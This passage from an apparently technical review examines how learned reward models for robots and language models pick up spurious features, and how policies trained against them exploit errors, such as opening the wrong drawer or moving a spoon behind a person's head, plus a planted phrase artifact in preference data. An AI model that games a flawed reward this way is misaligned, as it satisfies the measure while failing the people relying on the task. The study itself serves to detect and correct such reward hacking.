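| GPT-6.1 Sol | 36% | 33% |

RoboReward's figure is low partly because it is designed to grade whole attempts, and its five grades are too coarse to register most changes within an attempt. It did much better at sorting finished attempts. The 10% it rated highest contained about twice as many complete successes as a random 10% would.

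Robometer detected more than half of the cases in which a robot achieved something and then lost it, for example by knocking over a shelf it had just filled. Rewound videos resemble this kind of failure most closely, but the test can't show that rewinding was the reason for the result. VLAC-Cut was trained on real failures but still missed most of these losses. It also gave final scores typical of success to at least half of the attempts in which the robot made the right movements without the right effect, or broke a condition in the instruction.

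### Showing a model real failures

Tian and colleagues argue that good reward models need far more recordings of bad behaviour. They tested ReWiND, Robo-Dopamine and GVL on 723 RoboArena tasks, each with two to six attempts that people had scored. GVL prompts a general vision-language model, in this case GPT-5, to score the frames of a video in shuffled order. Accuracy was the share of pairs of attempts that a model ranked in the same order as people did, with 0.5 as chance.

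The three models scored between 0.72 and 0.77 on picking up and placing objects, and between 0.52 and 0.62 on tool use, such as wiping a whiteboard. In a recording from the researchers' laboratory, a robot lifted a lid and knocked it into a bowl that it had been instructed to avoid. All three models still gave high rewards.

Poor accuracy on hard tasks doesn't prove that a lack of failures caused it. The researchers therefore added examples of failure to GVL's prompt, without retraining the model, in three forms:

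1. a text summary of common failures on the task, condensed from the human evaluators' comments
2. the same text with video frames of real failures
3. the text, the frames and a reward for each frame.

Nobody had scored the failures frame by frame, so the researchers used GVL itself to produce the rewards. It scored each pair of attempts ten times, and the researchers kept a set of scores that ranked the pair the same way people had. They used the scores for the worse attempt as the example.

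Text alone made little or no difference. Adding video raised accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks such as placing and pushing, where failures are easy to recognise. On pouring and tool use, text and video were not enough, but scored videos raised accuracy by about 10%. In one example, a robot dropped its wiper, and GVL's score fell sharply at that moment only when the prompt included a scored failure. Tian and colleagues conclude that current models have trouble connecting a written description to a particular robot and viewpoint.

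The examples came from the same tasks that GVL judged, and human preferences helped select the scores. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether failures on one task help with another, or how much the same recordings would help in training. The hardest categories were also small, with 30 pouring tasks and 47 tool-use tasks.

Critics could reply that the cause lies elsewhere, for instance in cameras that don't record force or touch. Tian and colleagues answer that people judge these attempts accurately without such measurements. Critics could also suggest that models should instead report how uncertain they are. Tian and colleagues respond that this uncertainty is very hard to calibrate without failures, because measuring how often a model accepts failed attempts requires examples of them.

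### The price of a real failure

A robot has to carry out each failure in real time, and then someone has to reset the scene and perhaps replace what broke, whereas a language model can produce thousands of bad answers through computation alone. Researchers also tend to discard the robot failures they do record, because imitation learning relies on good demonstrations. Tian and colleagues mainly ask laboratories and companies to keep and release the failures that already occur in routine work. They consider it plausible to cause dangerous failures deliberately in controlled tests, but they don't ask for this.

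Such releases would remove recording shortcuts only if they included successes from the same setting. RoboArena meets this condition well because it runs several policies on the same robot from similar starting positions. But it is slow, because evaluators have to match the starting positions, make sure every policy runs safely and reset the scene after each attempt.

Manufactured negatives require no extra robot time, and they start with the same recording conditions as the successes. Lee and colleagues assembled 54,135 examples, only about 9,300 of them from RoboArena, while the RoboMIND dataset described by Liang and colleagues has about 5,000 real failures annotated with their causes. Making negatives still takes a lot of computing, because several models describe, rewrite and check each example. The process is too slow to run during reinforcement learning, so Lee and colleagues used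 its output to train a single faster model.

Simulators can add failures that would be too dangerous or expensive to stage. Tian and colleagues want to use these alongside real failures, with the real failures improving the simulator and the simulator producing variations to train the reward model. But Liang and colleagues warn that a model can learn artifacts of how a failure was generated instead of the failure itself. If every failure is simulated and every success is real, the model can tell them apart by the rendering alone. Adding simulated successes would correct this.

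## What can data augmentation remove, and what can it not?

Data augmentation changes the recording conditions but keeps the outcome, whereas a hard negative shows a failure under the recording conditions of a success. The training software applies a random change g, such as a crop or a shift in brightness, to each image x and trains the classifier on g(x) with the label of x. This makes the features that g alters less useful for predicting the label, but does not change how useful the other features are.

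The earlier formula for the ideal classifier shows what g has to achieve. As before, p₊ and p₋ are the densities of the positives and negatives, and a superscript g marks them after the change. If g alters only the recording features c and leaves the task features t alone, the log-odds are

log [p₊(t) / p₋(t)] + log [p₊^g(c) / p₋^g(c)],

assuming again that t and c are independent within each set. Augmentation works if the second term is zero for the images that the robot will record. For that, the changes must cover the real difference between the two sets, and the software must apply them to positives and negatives alike. They must also keep whatever decides success, or the first term shrinks too.

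### How each condition can fail

Suppose the engineer's photographs have an average brightness of 140 under the lamp and 100 in daylight, on a scale from 0 to 255. If her software shifts each photograph's brightness by up to 10 up or down, the successes range from 130 to 150 and the failures from 90 to 110, so brightness still separates them perfectly. With shifts of up to 50, the ranges are 90 to 190 and 50 to 150. Both original values now fall in the overlap, and the brightness of an unaltered photograph no longer affects the ideal score. But every training image brighter than 150 is still a success, so a robot would get more reward if it could brighten the image to 160 by moving the card towards the lamp.

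The lamp also casts shadows to one side, and the classifier can use those instead, because changing the brightness doesn't remove them. Changing the brightness also doesn't hide where objects stand on a table. Demonstrators' habits are even harder to remove. If an operator hesitates, recolouring the video leaves the hesitation in place. Removing it would mean editing the movement, which might also change whether the attempt succeeds.

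Colour changes can erase the cue that decides success. Suppose the instruction is to lift the red cube, every positive shows a raised red cube, and half the negatives show a raised green one. An ideal classifier gives the raised green cube a score of zero. If augmentation gives every cube a random hue, a raised cube of any colour appears in all the positives and half the negatives, so the classifier scores it 0.67. Heavy blur could similarly hide the one-millimetre gap that matters in the memory-card task.

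Augmenting only the successes creates a new spurious feature, the edit itself. Suppose an engineer has equal numbers of successes and failures, and uses an image generator to replace the background in half the successes. Unedited images are now half as common among the successes, so an ideal classifier halves their odds of success. An unedited image that used to score 0.90 now scores 0.82, which is below the threshold of 0.85 in *PAKT*. If she edits every success, the classifier gives all unedited images a score of zero, including every image the robot records.

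### Distorted images and memorised blocks

In the block-lifting experiments, Żołna and colleagues randomly changed the brightness, contrast and saturation of the discriminator's images, cropped and rotated them, and added noise. When the robot had several cameras, they also dropped some of the views at random, always keeping at least one. They repeated two tasks without any of these changes. The table gives approximate scores out of 200, each the best average in the first 12 hours of training.

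| Task | Method | With augmentation | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube | GAIL with adaptive stopping | 165 | 115 |
| Lift a cube | TRAIL | 155 | 165 |
| Lift a cube, two extra blocks | GAIL with adaptive stopping | 30 | 5 |
| Lift a cube, two extra blocks | TRAIL | 180 | 10 |

With the extra blocks in the scene, augmentation was necessary but not enough for the standard discriminator. It raised the score only from 5 to 30, probably because none of the distortions moves one block relative to another. A crop or rotation moves all the blocks together, so the discriminator can still recognise a layout it has memorised.

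TRAIL's constraint on early frames also failed without augmentation, possibly because it covers only 1,000 demonstration frames, ten from each of 100 recordings. A large network could memorise those frames as exceptions and still use the block positions elsewhere. Augmentation would make memorising them harder by distorting the images differently each time, but the experiment didn't test this explanation or measure the effect of each distortion separately.

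The table doesn't include plain GAIL, which has no adaptive stopping. Augmentation always helped plain GAIL too, but the agent usually still failed to learn. Żołna and colleagues also tried adding spectral normalisation, which limits how sharply a network's output can change. GAIL with this change did slightly better than the plain version but still failed when the scene contained irrelevant objects.

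### Painting new objects into the scene

Image generators can make changes that crops and colour shifts can't, such as adding an irrelevant object. *Scaling Robot Learning with Semantically Imagined Experience* (Yu, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) includes an early test of this on a success detector. The team had recordings of a robot placing things in empty drawers and wanted a detector that also worked on cluttered ones. In the recordings, any object in the drawer was a strong sign of success, but that sign is unreliable when the drawer already contains other objects.

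Their method, ROSIE, finds the region to change in each frame, such as the inside of the drawer. It leaves out the robot's arm and the object in its hand, and paints new objects into the rest of the region. They applied ROSIE to 22,764 recordings to make one set with chip bags in the drawer and another with soda cans, then used the results to fine-tune a CLIP-based detector. They tested the detector on 76 familiar episodes and 58 with unfamiliar clutter, using the F1 score, which is 1 only if the detector finds every success and accepts no failure.

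| Training data | F1, familiar drawers | F1, cluttered drawers |
|---|---|---|
| Original recordings | 0.66 | 0.19 |
| With generated chip bags | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| With generated chip bags and cans | 0.66 | 0.57 |

Each generated set was as large as the original, so the detector also trained on more images. The extra images probably don't explain the gain, because the score on familiar drawers barely changed. Even the best detector was far from reliable, and an F1 score alone doesn't show whether its remaining errors were false successes or missed successes.

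Generated chip bags can also make a label wrong. If the instruction names a green bag and the generator paints one into a failed attempt, the image shows a success but keeps its failure label. ROSIE also edits each frame separately, so a painted object can look different from one frame to the next. This didn't harm the robot policies Yu and colleagues trained, but a reward model that receives video could use the flicker to recognise edited clips. That would matter if edited clips were more common for one outcome than the other.

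### Edits that keep the progress label

More recently, *Robo-Dopamine 2.0* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses generated edits to train a progress model. Starting from successful recordings, an image generator changes the background, adds or removes irrelevant objects, recolours them, or puts something in front of the scene. Each edited frame keeps the progress value of the original. The model also trains on pairs that show the same moment before and after editing, with a target of zero progress between them.

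Several rules keep the edits from changing the task. The robot's pose must stay fixed, and if the task instruction names an object's colour, the generator may recolour only other objects. Background changes start in the first frame, so they don't appear just as the robot reaches the object. The generator must also preserve exposure, sharpness, noise and compression, which should leave fewer traces of editing.

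The same generator produced this model's failure examples, using edits that change the label, such as removing the object from a closed gripper. Edits that keep the label leave similar traces, so the model can't treat every edited image as a failure. But every source recording was a success, so all the failure examples are edited images. An ideal classifier could still learn that an unedited image never shows a failure, although every real failure during practice is unedited.

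In practice the model still gave useful rewards. Xu and colleagues trained policies on three simulated tasks and on a real task that required four insertions in a row. They compared reward models with and without the edited data, and with and without earlier frames from the current attempt.

| Earlier frames supplied | Edited training data | Simulated success | Real insertions out of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
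| No | No | 72.2% | 46 |
| No | Yes | 80.6% | 50 |
| Yes | No | 75.1% | 67 |
| Yes | Yes | 86.8% | 71 |

Edited data helped in every comparison, though on the real robot it added only 4 insertions out of 80. The researchers trained each version once, so a difference that small may be due to chance. The edited data also combined artificial failures with changed backgrounds and colours, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed. The gain may have come mostly from the artificial failures.

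A separate test used only edits that preserve the label and measured how well estimated progress followed the order of frames. Without earlier frames, the new model's rank correlation was 0.906, below the original Robo-Dopamine model's 0.939. With frames from the unedited source recording, it reached 0.958. The new model had trained with such frames, so leaving them out put it at a disadvantage. But the 0.958 is optimistic, because a robot at work has no unedited version of its own attempt.

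Putting an object in front of the scene can also hide what decides success, which an edit must preserve. If a painted hand covers the gripper, the label still gives the true progress, but the image may no longer show it. In one plotted example, the original model's estimate stayed near zero through the middle of an episode with a blocked view. A model trained on edited data recovered much of the true progress curve, and one that also received context frames, which supply some of the missing evidence, came closest.

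### Showing the same state from many cameras

In a simulator, the engineer can change the viewpoint without an image generator by rendering each state from several cameras. The label stays correct because the state is the same. *Rewarding DINO* (Krack, Jülg and colleagues, 2026) did this for a reward model that receives two images and an instruction. They randomised the position of the camera on the gripper and picked the second view from several other cameras. The training set had about 170,000 states and 810,000 images, or nearly five per state. The model learned to predict which of two states had the higher hand-written reward.

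If the choice of camera doesn't depend on the reward, the viewpoint carries no information about which state is better, which satisfies the requirement to treat both sets alike. On new simulated recordings, the model ranked more than 80% of pairs correctly when the two rewards differed by 0.06 to 0.7 on a normalised scale. But that figure uses the best camera arrangement and instruction wording for each task, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy varies with the camera.

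Krack and colleagues also trained the model on a simulated copy of a real robot setup, filmed from different angles, and then applied it to the real robot picking up a cube. The predicted reward had a plausible shape, but they had no true reward to compare it with. They didn't train a version with fixed cameras, so the contribution of the varied views is unknown. The viewpoint tests of Robometer described earlier are clearer evidence that coverage matters, because on two of four tasks the fine-tuned model did much worse from directions far outside its training range.

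The choice of views can matter a lot when training robot policies. In *InfiNoVA* (2026), a policy trained from one viewpoint succeeded in about 65% of trials from that viewpoint but only 7.5% from random ones. Adding views generated by an older method, VISTA, left the average at 7.5%, while the paper's own generated views raised it to 40.5%. *ExoGS* (2026), which trains policies on synthetic images, found that varying the viewpoint and colours helped most. Changing the objects' positions added little, because the recordings already covered many positions and the synthetic images differed from real ones mainly in colour and light.

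These results don't carry over directly to rewards. A policy that learns by imitation has no negative examples, so augmentation can't give it a marker that separates successes from failures. A reward model trained on the same generated views could fail by learning such a marker if only its success examples included those views.

### Recombining prompts and answers

Reward models for language models usually learn from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of which people preferred. If the preferred answers tend to be longer or use more bold type, the reward model can learn to reward length or formatting. In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) addressed this by pairing prompts with answers written for other prompts.

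For each prompt, they borrow the preferred and rejected answers from two other prompts, chosen at random. This gives 14 new comparisons.

- In eight of them, one of the prompt's own answers competes with a borrowed one, and the prompt's own answer always wins, even if people had originally rejected it.
- In the other six, two borrowed answers compete, and the label is a tie.

Suppose 60% of preferred answers and 40% of rejected ones are long. In the eight comparisons with a winner, each of the prompt's own two answers wins four times, so half the winners are preferred answers and half are rejected ones. The losers are split the same way. Half the winners and half the losers are therefore long, so length doesn't predict which answer wins. The ties don't reward length either.

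An ideal classifier could still reward length after training on these examples, although Liu and colleagues argue that this training removes the artifact's effect on the preference. In the original comparisons, both answers fit the prompt and the preferred one is still more often the longer one. The classifier could therefore reward length when both answers fit the prompt and ignore it otherwise. This matters because nearly all of a language model's answers fit the prompt when it trains against the reward.

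The experiments suggest that the two situations are less distinct in real networks. The researchers started with 700,000 comparisons and expanded the set to 2.4 million by adding recombined ones that their first reward model judged badly. They tested the resulting models on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model picks the better of two answers.

| Category | Original data | With recombined examples |
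|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.77% | 96.51% |
| Difficult chat | 51.54% | 65.57% |
| Safety | 78.54% | 83.90% |
| Reasoning | 94.58% | 90.62% |
| Average | 80.61% | 84.15% |

Language models trained on the new model's rankings wrote shorter answers, averaging 1,723 characters instead of 2,416. Their length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 rose from 33.5% to 52.5%. ODIN, an older method that explicitly separates length from quality, led to even shorter answers, at 1,559 characters, and a win rate of 48.3%. ODIN thus achieved much of the same improvement by correcting for length alone, but recombination doesn't require anyone to identify the artifact first.

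To test this on a planted artifact, the researchers put the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" before 10% of the preferred answers in the training data. They generated 8 or 64 answers per prompt, added the phrase to some at random, and selected the answer each reward model scored highest. The answers selected using the model trained with recombined examples contained the phrase less often than those selected using the standard model.

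The main drawback is the fall in reasoning accuracy. Liu and colleagues suggest that such artifacts affect mathematics and code less, so there was less to gain from removing them. The labels may also have done some harm, because they always rank a wrong solution to the given problem above a correct solution to a different one. Those comparisons teach the model to check whether an answer is on topic, which doesn't help it detect a wrong proof that is on topic.

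## How can an inherited artifact be found before it shapes the policy?

Most of these corrections work only on an artifact that someone already suspects. The usual check on a finished classifier is its accuracy on held-out recordings, but this can't reveal an artifact that those recordings share with the training set.

### When the test set shares the artifact

The classifier in the two-camera example was right on 94.5% of held-out recordings. Its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random success above a random failure, would be 0.99, where 0.5 is chance. If the engineer builds another test set in which each camera films half the successes and half the failures, accuracy falls to 50%, because which recordings the classifier accepts still depends only on the camera. Its AUROC falls to 0.70, although it is 0.90 within each camera's recordings.

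Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, measured how badly policies can perform when the reward model's test accuracy is high. They trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons between simulated attempts, using the true reward to decide which attempt in each pair was better. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

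| Task | Accuracy on test comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded attempts approached the mouth from the front. The model learned to reward a lower signed distance between spoon and mouth, which keeps falling after the spoon has passed the mouth. The policy therefore moved the spoon towards the head and even behind it. Weak policy training can't explain these results, because each learned reward gave the failed policy a higher score than the policy trained on the true reward.

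In the reaching task, removing inputs that don't affect the true reward, such as joint angles, drastically improved the policy but raised test accuracy only slightly. Some models with more than 99% test accuracy still produced poor policies.

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) give a theoretical result of this kind in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*: low training error does not guarantee low regret. Regret is the true reward that a policy loses compared with the best possible policy. A standard bound, separate from the paper's own proof, shows when the guarantee fails. Let d(x) be the share of the test data made up of behaviour x, π(x) its share of the policy's attempts, and e(x) the size of the reward error on it. Then

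Σ π(x) e(x) ≤ max over x of [ π(x) / d(x) ] × Σ d(x) e(x).

If a policy makes a behaviour more common than it was in the test recordings, the classifier's average error can rise by up to the same factor. Suppose one test recording in 1,000 shows the card held in the air under the lamp, and the classifier gives it a reward of 1 instead of 0. This mistake adds 0.001 to the test error. If the policy always holds the card there, the classifier's average error on its attempts is 1, and the policy never inserts a card.

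If every behaviour the policy can produce appears in at least one of every 1,000 recordings, a test error of 0.00001 keeps the average error below 0.01 for any policy, and the regret below 0.02. No test error is low enough to guarantee these limits if the policy can produce a behaviour that never occurs in the data.

### Tests on existing recordings

The easiest test needs only frames from before the task begins. The engineer trains a small classifier to tell her successful recordings from her failed ones, using only images of the card still in its tray. If it beats chance on held-out recordings, the two sets differ in something other than the insertion. She should hold out whole recordings rather than individual frames, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. With one frame from each of 100 held-out recordings, half of them successes, guessing gives an accuracy of 50% with a standard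 deviation of 5 points. An accuracy of 60% is therefore borderline evidence of a difference, and 95% is strong evidence.

This shows that an artifact exists, but not that the reward classifier uses it. To find out, she can run the classifier on the same early frames. If its average score is 0.40 for frames from successful recordings and 0.05 for frames from failed ones, it is responding to the difference. Like the constraint in TRAIL, which also relies on early frames, this test misses differences that appear later and can wrongly flag a better starting position as an artifact.

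Once a test has found a problem, Tien and colleagues identify the feature by calculating how much a small change in each input would change the learned reward. In the reaching task, the reward rose with the speed of one joint, which explains why the robot folded its arm and spun. The result is easy to interpret when each input has a name. With images, the same calculation picks out pixels, and someone still has to work out what they have in common.

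Comparing the classifier's scores on training and held-out demonstrations takes almost as little effort. A large gap indicates memorisation, as with the block layouts that Żołna and colleagues studied. But the lamp would not produce a gap, because it lit both sets of demonstrations.

Holding out a whole session, operator or camera makes the comparison more informative. If scores fall on a held-out session, the classifier may depend on something specific to the training sessions. The held-out session needs both successes and failures to show whether the classifier still separates them. An equal drop in both sets of scores preserves their order, but a drop in success scores alone can make successes indistinguishable from failures.

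### Changing one thing at a time

Paired videos take more work, because the engineer has to record or render the same attempt under two conditions. But they let her measure the effect of one factor directly, as the earlier tests of camera angle did. She should also score an unchanged copy that has gone through the same recording or rendering process, since that process alone may change the score.

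She should pair failures as well as successes. If daylight lowers the score of a finished insertion from 0.95 to 0.60 and the threshold is 0.85, the robot gets no reward for a success. If the lamp raises the score of a loose card from 0.10 to 0.90, the robot is rewarded for a failure, and training will probably make that failure more common. A test that used only successful demonstrations would miss this second error.

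How much a change in score matters also depends on the gap between success and failure scores. A shift of 0.05 is minor if successes score 0.90 and failures 0.10, but it can put a failure above a success if they score 0.52 and 0.49. Tests that vary one factor at a time can still miss combined effects, such as a shadow that raises the score only under the lamp.

### Accuracy for each type of failure

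To measure accuracy for each type of failure, someone first has to watch the failed attempts and sort them by cause. *CriticHack* shows why this is useful. In its main experiment, a simulated robot has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 millimetres. The upper drawer starts partly open. If the robot pulls the upper drawer more than 20 millimetres further and doesn't complete the task, the attempt counts as a wrong-object failure.

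The initial policy made 512 attempts, of which 88 succeeded, 72 were wrong-object failures and 352 failed in other ways, usually with little progress. Robometer separated successes from all failures with an AUROC of 0.850. Against wrong-object failures alone, its AUROC was 0.539, barely better than chance.

The overall figure is a weighted average. If S stands for successes, W for wrong-object failures, N for other failures and F for all failures, then

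AUROC(S, F) = λ AUROC(S, W) + (1 − λ) AUROC(S, N),

where λ is the share of failures that involve the wrong object. Here λ is 72/424, or about 17%, and the AUROC against other failures is 0.914, so

0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.850.

An engineer who saw only Robometer's overall AUROC of 0.85 couldn't tell how well it handled wrong-object failures, which mattered most. The overall AUROC would have been 0.76 if Robometer had scored all of those failures above every success, and 0.93 if it had scored them all below every success.

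### Success and wrong-object failures rise together

The researchers then trained policies against frozen rewards. They classified each attempt using the simulator's record of the drawers, which the reward models never received. Each training run had 40 rounds of 126 episodes. The table shows the change from the initial policy, which succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%.

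| Reward | Success, points | Wrong-object failures, points |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer with progress rewards and automatic stopping | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| True task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The results for Robometer and true completion each average five training runs, and the other two each average three. All five Robometer runs raised both outcomes. Because the runs with the true reward used the same policy, scene and training method, the extra wrong-object failures must come from the learned reward. Checking only Robometer's AUROC and the policy's success rate would have missed them.

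Most new wrong-object failures came from attempts that had already failed in other ways, not from successes. The researchers repeated the experiment with another initial policy and a different drawer layout, then compared attempts from the same starting conditions before and after training. Across five runs, 302 attempts that had failed in other ways became successes, and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, and 50 wrong-object failures became successes.

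The effect also appeared on a real Franka robot arm. For each reward, the researchers took three policies trained in simulation and ran each one 40 times without further training. They also ran the initial policy 120 times.

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on true completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |

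The two trained groups differed by 14.2 points in wrong-object failures, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25 points. The difference in success was too small to distinguish from chance. All training took place in simulation, so the trials show that the learned behaviour carries over to a real robot, but not how a policy would change if it were trained on one.

### Which failures will training make more common?

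*CriticHack* explains the result with a formula for training that limits how far a policy moves from its starting point. Let π₀ be the initial distribution of attempts and r(τ) the reward for attempt τ. Training maximises

E_π[ r(τ) ] − β KL(π ‖ π₀),

where the KL divergence measures how much the two distributions differ, and a larger β makes moving away more costly. The optimal distribution is

π(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) e^{r(τ)/β}.

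Each attempt thus becomes more or less common according to an exponential function of its reward. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) concludes that measuring how well a reward model serves the optimised policy requires weighting the reference data exponentially. Errors on high-scoring attempts then count for more than they do in ordinary test error.

When β is large, optimisation is weak and e^{r/β} is close to 1 + r/β. If p₀(c) is the initial share of outcome c, r̄_c its average reward and r̄ the average over all attempts, the new share is approximately

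p₀(c) [ 1 + (r̄_c − r̄)/β ].

An outcome therefore becomes more common when its average reward exceeds the overall average. In the drawer task, Robometer's average reward was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 across all attempts, which implies about 0.18 for the remaining failures. With β at 5, the formula raises successes from 17.2% to 18.3% of attempts and wrong-object failures from 14.1% to 14.9%, while other failures fall from 68.7% to 66.8%. Wrong-object failures increase despite scoring below successes because they still score above the overall average, which the many low-scoring failures pull down.

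Under strong optimisation, the highest-scoring attempts matter more than the averages. The researchers also ran a restricted form of training in which the policy could only choose among 24 fixed sequences of random noise, each producing different movements. In one drawer run, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 while wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54, so the policy's falling success rate would have revealed the problem in this case.

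In these restricted runs, the predicted changes in wrong-object failures had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the measured changes across 26 combinations of task, reward and training run. The predictions used the reward gain that each training run had reached, so they were not pure forecasts. In the drawer settings with Robometer, the difference r̄_c − r̄, which doesn't depend on that gain, still had a correlation of 0.80 with the measured changes. The initial AUROC between successes and wrong-object failures had a correlation of only 0.10.

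### Nine checks

An engineer can use this rule to check a candidate reward before training. She lets the initial policy make a few hundred attempts, labels each by outcome and scores them with the reward. She then compares the average score of wrong-object failures with that of the attempts they could replace. The researchers used between 120 and 512 attempts per check, few enough for a person to label from video on a physical robot. One training run used 5,040.

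In the second task, the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a wooden block and leave a decoy cube alone. The initial policy chose a cube mostly by its position, so when it stacked the decoy, it did so instead of stacking the target. The relevant comparison was therefore with successful stacks, not all attempts.

The next table gives all nine checks. The last column is the change in wrong-object failures minus the change under the true reward.

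| Task | Reward | Predicted to rise? | Wrong-object rate before and after | Difference, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer | Robometer | Yes | 14% → 25% | +9.2 |
| Drawer | RoboReward-8B | Yes | 14% → 26% | +9.7 |
| Drawer | Robometer with progress rewards and stopping | Yes | 14% → 25% | +9.2 |
| Drawer, other policy and layout | Robometer | Yes | 17% → 20% | +5.3 |
| Drawer | Re-rendered Robometer | No | 14% → 16% | 0.0 |
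| Stacking, target in first position, near-red decoy | Robometer | Yes | 20% → 69% | +68.8 |
| Stacking, target in second position, near-red decoy | Robometer | No | 18% → 0% | 0.0 |
| Stacking, target in first position, near-red or blue decoy | Robometer | No | 18% → 0% | 0.0 |
| Stacking, target in first position, near-red decoy | Re-rendered Robometer | No | 20% → 0% | 0.0 |

All nine predictions were correct. The researchers made seven of them before training and the other two, for Robometer on the drawer task, afterwards. This is encouraging, but the evidence is limited because all nine studies come from one research group and cover only two tasks.

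The stacking results also show how the check can go wrong. With the target in the second position, Robometer gave decoy stacks an average score of about 0.52, compared with 0.34 for all attempts and 0.73 for target stacks. An engineer who compared decoy stacks only with all attempts would have expected them to become more common, but they disappeared. The engineer therefore has to know which behaviours the policy is choosing between, which may be hard to tell when its behaviour is more varied.

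She also has to decide in advance which failure to look for, but it doesn't have to involve the wrong object. To look for an artifact, she could label attempts by whether the card passed under the lamp, or by whether the gripper blocked the camera, then compare the average scores in the same way. The formula applies to any such label, though the experiments tested it only on wrong-object failures.

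### Removing credit for the wrong object

If the check fails, the reward has to change. Limiting training only delays the problem, because wrong-object failures kept rising as the policy moved away from its starting point. The re-rendered reward described earlier scores an attempt after returning the irrelevant objects to their initial poses. In the drawer task, it lowered the average score for wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19. This was below the new overall average of 0.27, so the check predicted that these failures would not increase.

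Training on this reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9 points, close to the results with the true reward. In the stacking arrangement that Robometer had handled worst, success rose from 19% to 82%, and the three final policies never stacked the decoy. On the real robot, policies trained in simulation with the re-rendered reward opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of 120 trials.

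Rendering the final scene again without moving anything back did not help, so the second rendering wasn't responsible for the improvement. A simpler repair was to give no reward whenever an irrelevant object moved by more than 1 millimetre. In the drawer task, the initial policy had moved another drawer that far in 85 of its 88 successes, and training with this rule reduced successes from 88 to 25 out of 512.

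### A grounding failure, not a recording artifact

In the drawer task, Robometer failed at grounding, which means connecting the words of the instruction to the right object in the scene. This error differs from the one in the engineer's lamp example because the successes and wrong-object failures came from the same policy, camera and room, so recording conditions did not separate them.

The researchers confirmed this by keeping the videos and changing the instruction. When they replaced "middle drawer" with "top drawer", the average score for opening the middle drawer rose from 0.68 to 0.75, although this was now the wrong action. The score for opening the top drawer changed only from 0.62 to 0.60. With the instruction "pick up the cup", both scores fell below 0.02. Robometer's scores thus reflected the kind of task but not which drawer the instruction named, and RoboReward-8B made the same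 error.

*CriticHack* links the failure to missing hard negatives and recommends adding training examples that show the same action on another object in the scene. The researchers didn't retrain either model on such examples, so the explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. Matching the cameras or varying the lighting would probably not help, because neither teaches the model to tell the drawers apart.

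Robometer's scores on the stacking task show a bias that looks more like a spurious feature. Stacks from the second position scored higher than stacks from the first, whichever cube the robot had used. With the near-red decoy, this difference was larger than the difference between the right and wrong cubes. The study doesn't trace the bias to anything in Robometer's training data.

### Elapsed time mistaken for progress

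RRM-Bench-1K, the benchmark that Liang and colleagues built for their survey, tests whether reward models can tell elapsed time from progress. Its 1,117 videos show five types of robot, controlled by learned policies, attempting 52 tasks. Annotators marked when the robot met each condition of the task and when a condition was no longer met. A program turned these marks into a score over time. The score fell at least once in more than half of the attempts.

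A common test of progress models is how well their scores correlate with elapsed time on successful videos. The table compares that correlation with the F1 score for detecting drops in the true score. The method in the first row ignores the video and reports only how much time has passed. PRIMO-R1 reasons in words about progress, and GPT-6.1 Sol received all the sampled frames of each video in order.

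| Evaluator | Correlation with elapsed time | F1 for falls |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time alone | 1.000 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.898 | 0.366 |
| Robometer | 0.832 | 0.214 |
| PRIMO-R1 | 0.828 | 0.154 |
| RoboReward (4 billion parameters) | 0.807 | 0.072 |
| VLAC-Cut | 0.695 | 0.272 |

A clock gets the best possible result on the common test, which supports the earlier warning about agreement with frame order. The benchmark also includes attempts that ended incomplete or lost progress. On most of these, the scores of nearly two thirds of the 27 evaluators followed elapsed time more closely than the state of the task.

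Accuracy has a similar flaw. Of the 17,381 one-second changes that the benchmark scores, only 1,702 are falls. A program that always answers "rising" is right 90.2% of the time, more often than the most accurate evaluator, which reached 86.5%. Reporting accuracy on falls separately exposes this problem, just as separating failures by type exposed the errors in the drawer task.

Results on a broad benchmark may also be a poor guide to how a model will do on a particular task. The benchmark includes 34 failed attempts in which the robot made the right movements without effect or broke a condition in the instruction. Robometer gave only 9% of them a final score as high as the median for completed attempts. Yet in the drawer task, it scored failures involving the wrong object almost as highly as successes. An engineer should therefore test a general model on her own policy's failures, even if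 it did well elsewhere.

### When the camera misses the evidence

More than a third of the benchmark's single-camera views show too little to judge the task fully. Liang and colleagues tested evaluators on the same moments of the same attempt from one of these views and from a sufficient one, so that only the camera changed. The average of the F1 scores for rises and falls was lower with the insufficient view for nearly every model. Robometer's fell from 0.582 to 0.527, and the smaller RynnValue model's fell from 0.572 to 0.450.

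None of the evaluators could report that a view was insufficient. When an image showed nothing relevant to the task, most models that compared two frames still reported progress. The general-purpose models among them had to guess, because their prompt allowed only "closer to the goal" or "further from it", but they mostly guessed "closer". Models that received the whole video tended to keep their score constant, which is more sensible, although the benchmark counts it as an error.

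Extra cameras helped the five evaluators that have a separate input for each view. All five did better with an insufficient main view and two other cameras than with a sufficient view alone. An engineer can test for this problem by labelling some frames by what they show, regardless of whether the attempt succeeded. If the classifier is as confident when the slot is hidden as when it is visible, its confidence can't come from the card.

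### What to measure while the policy trains

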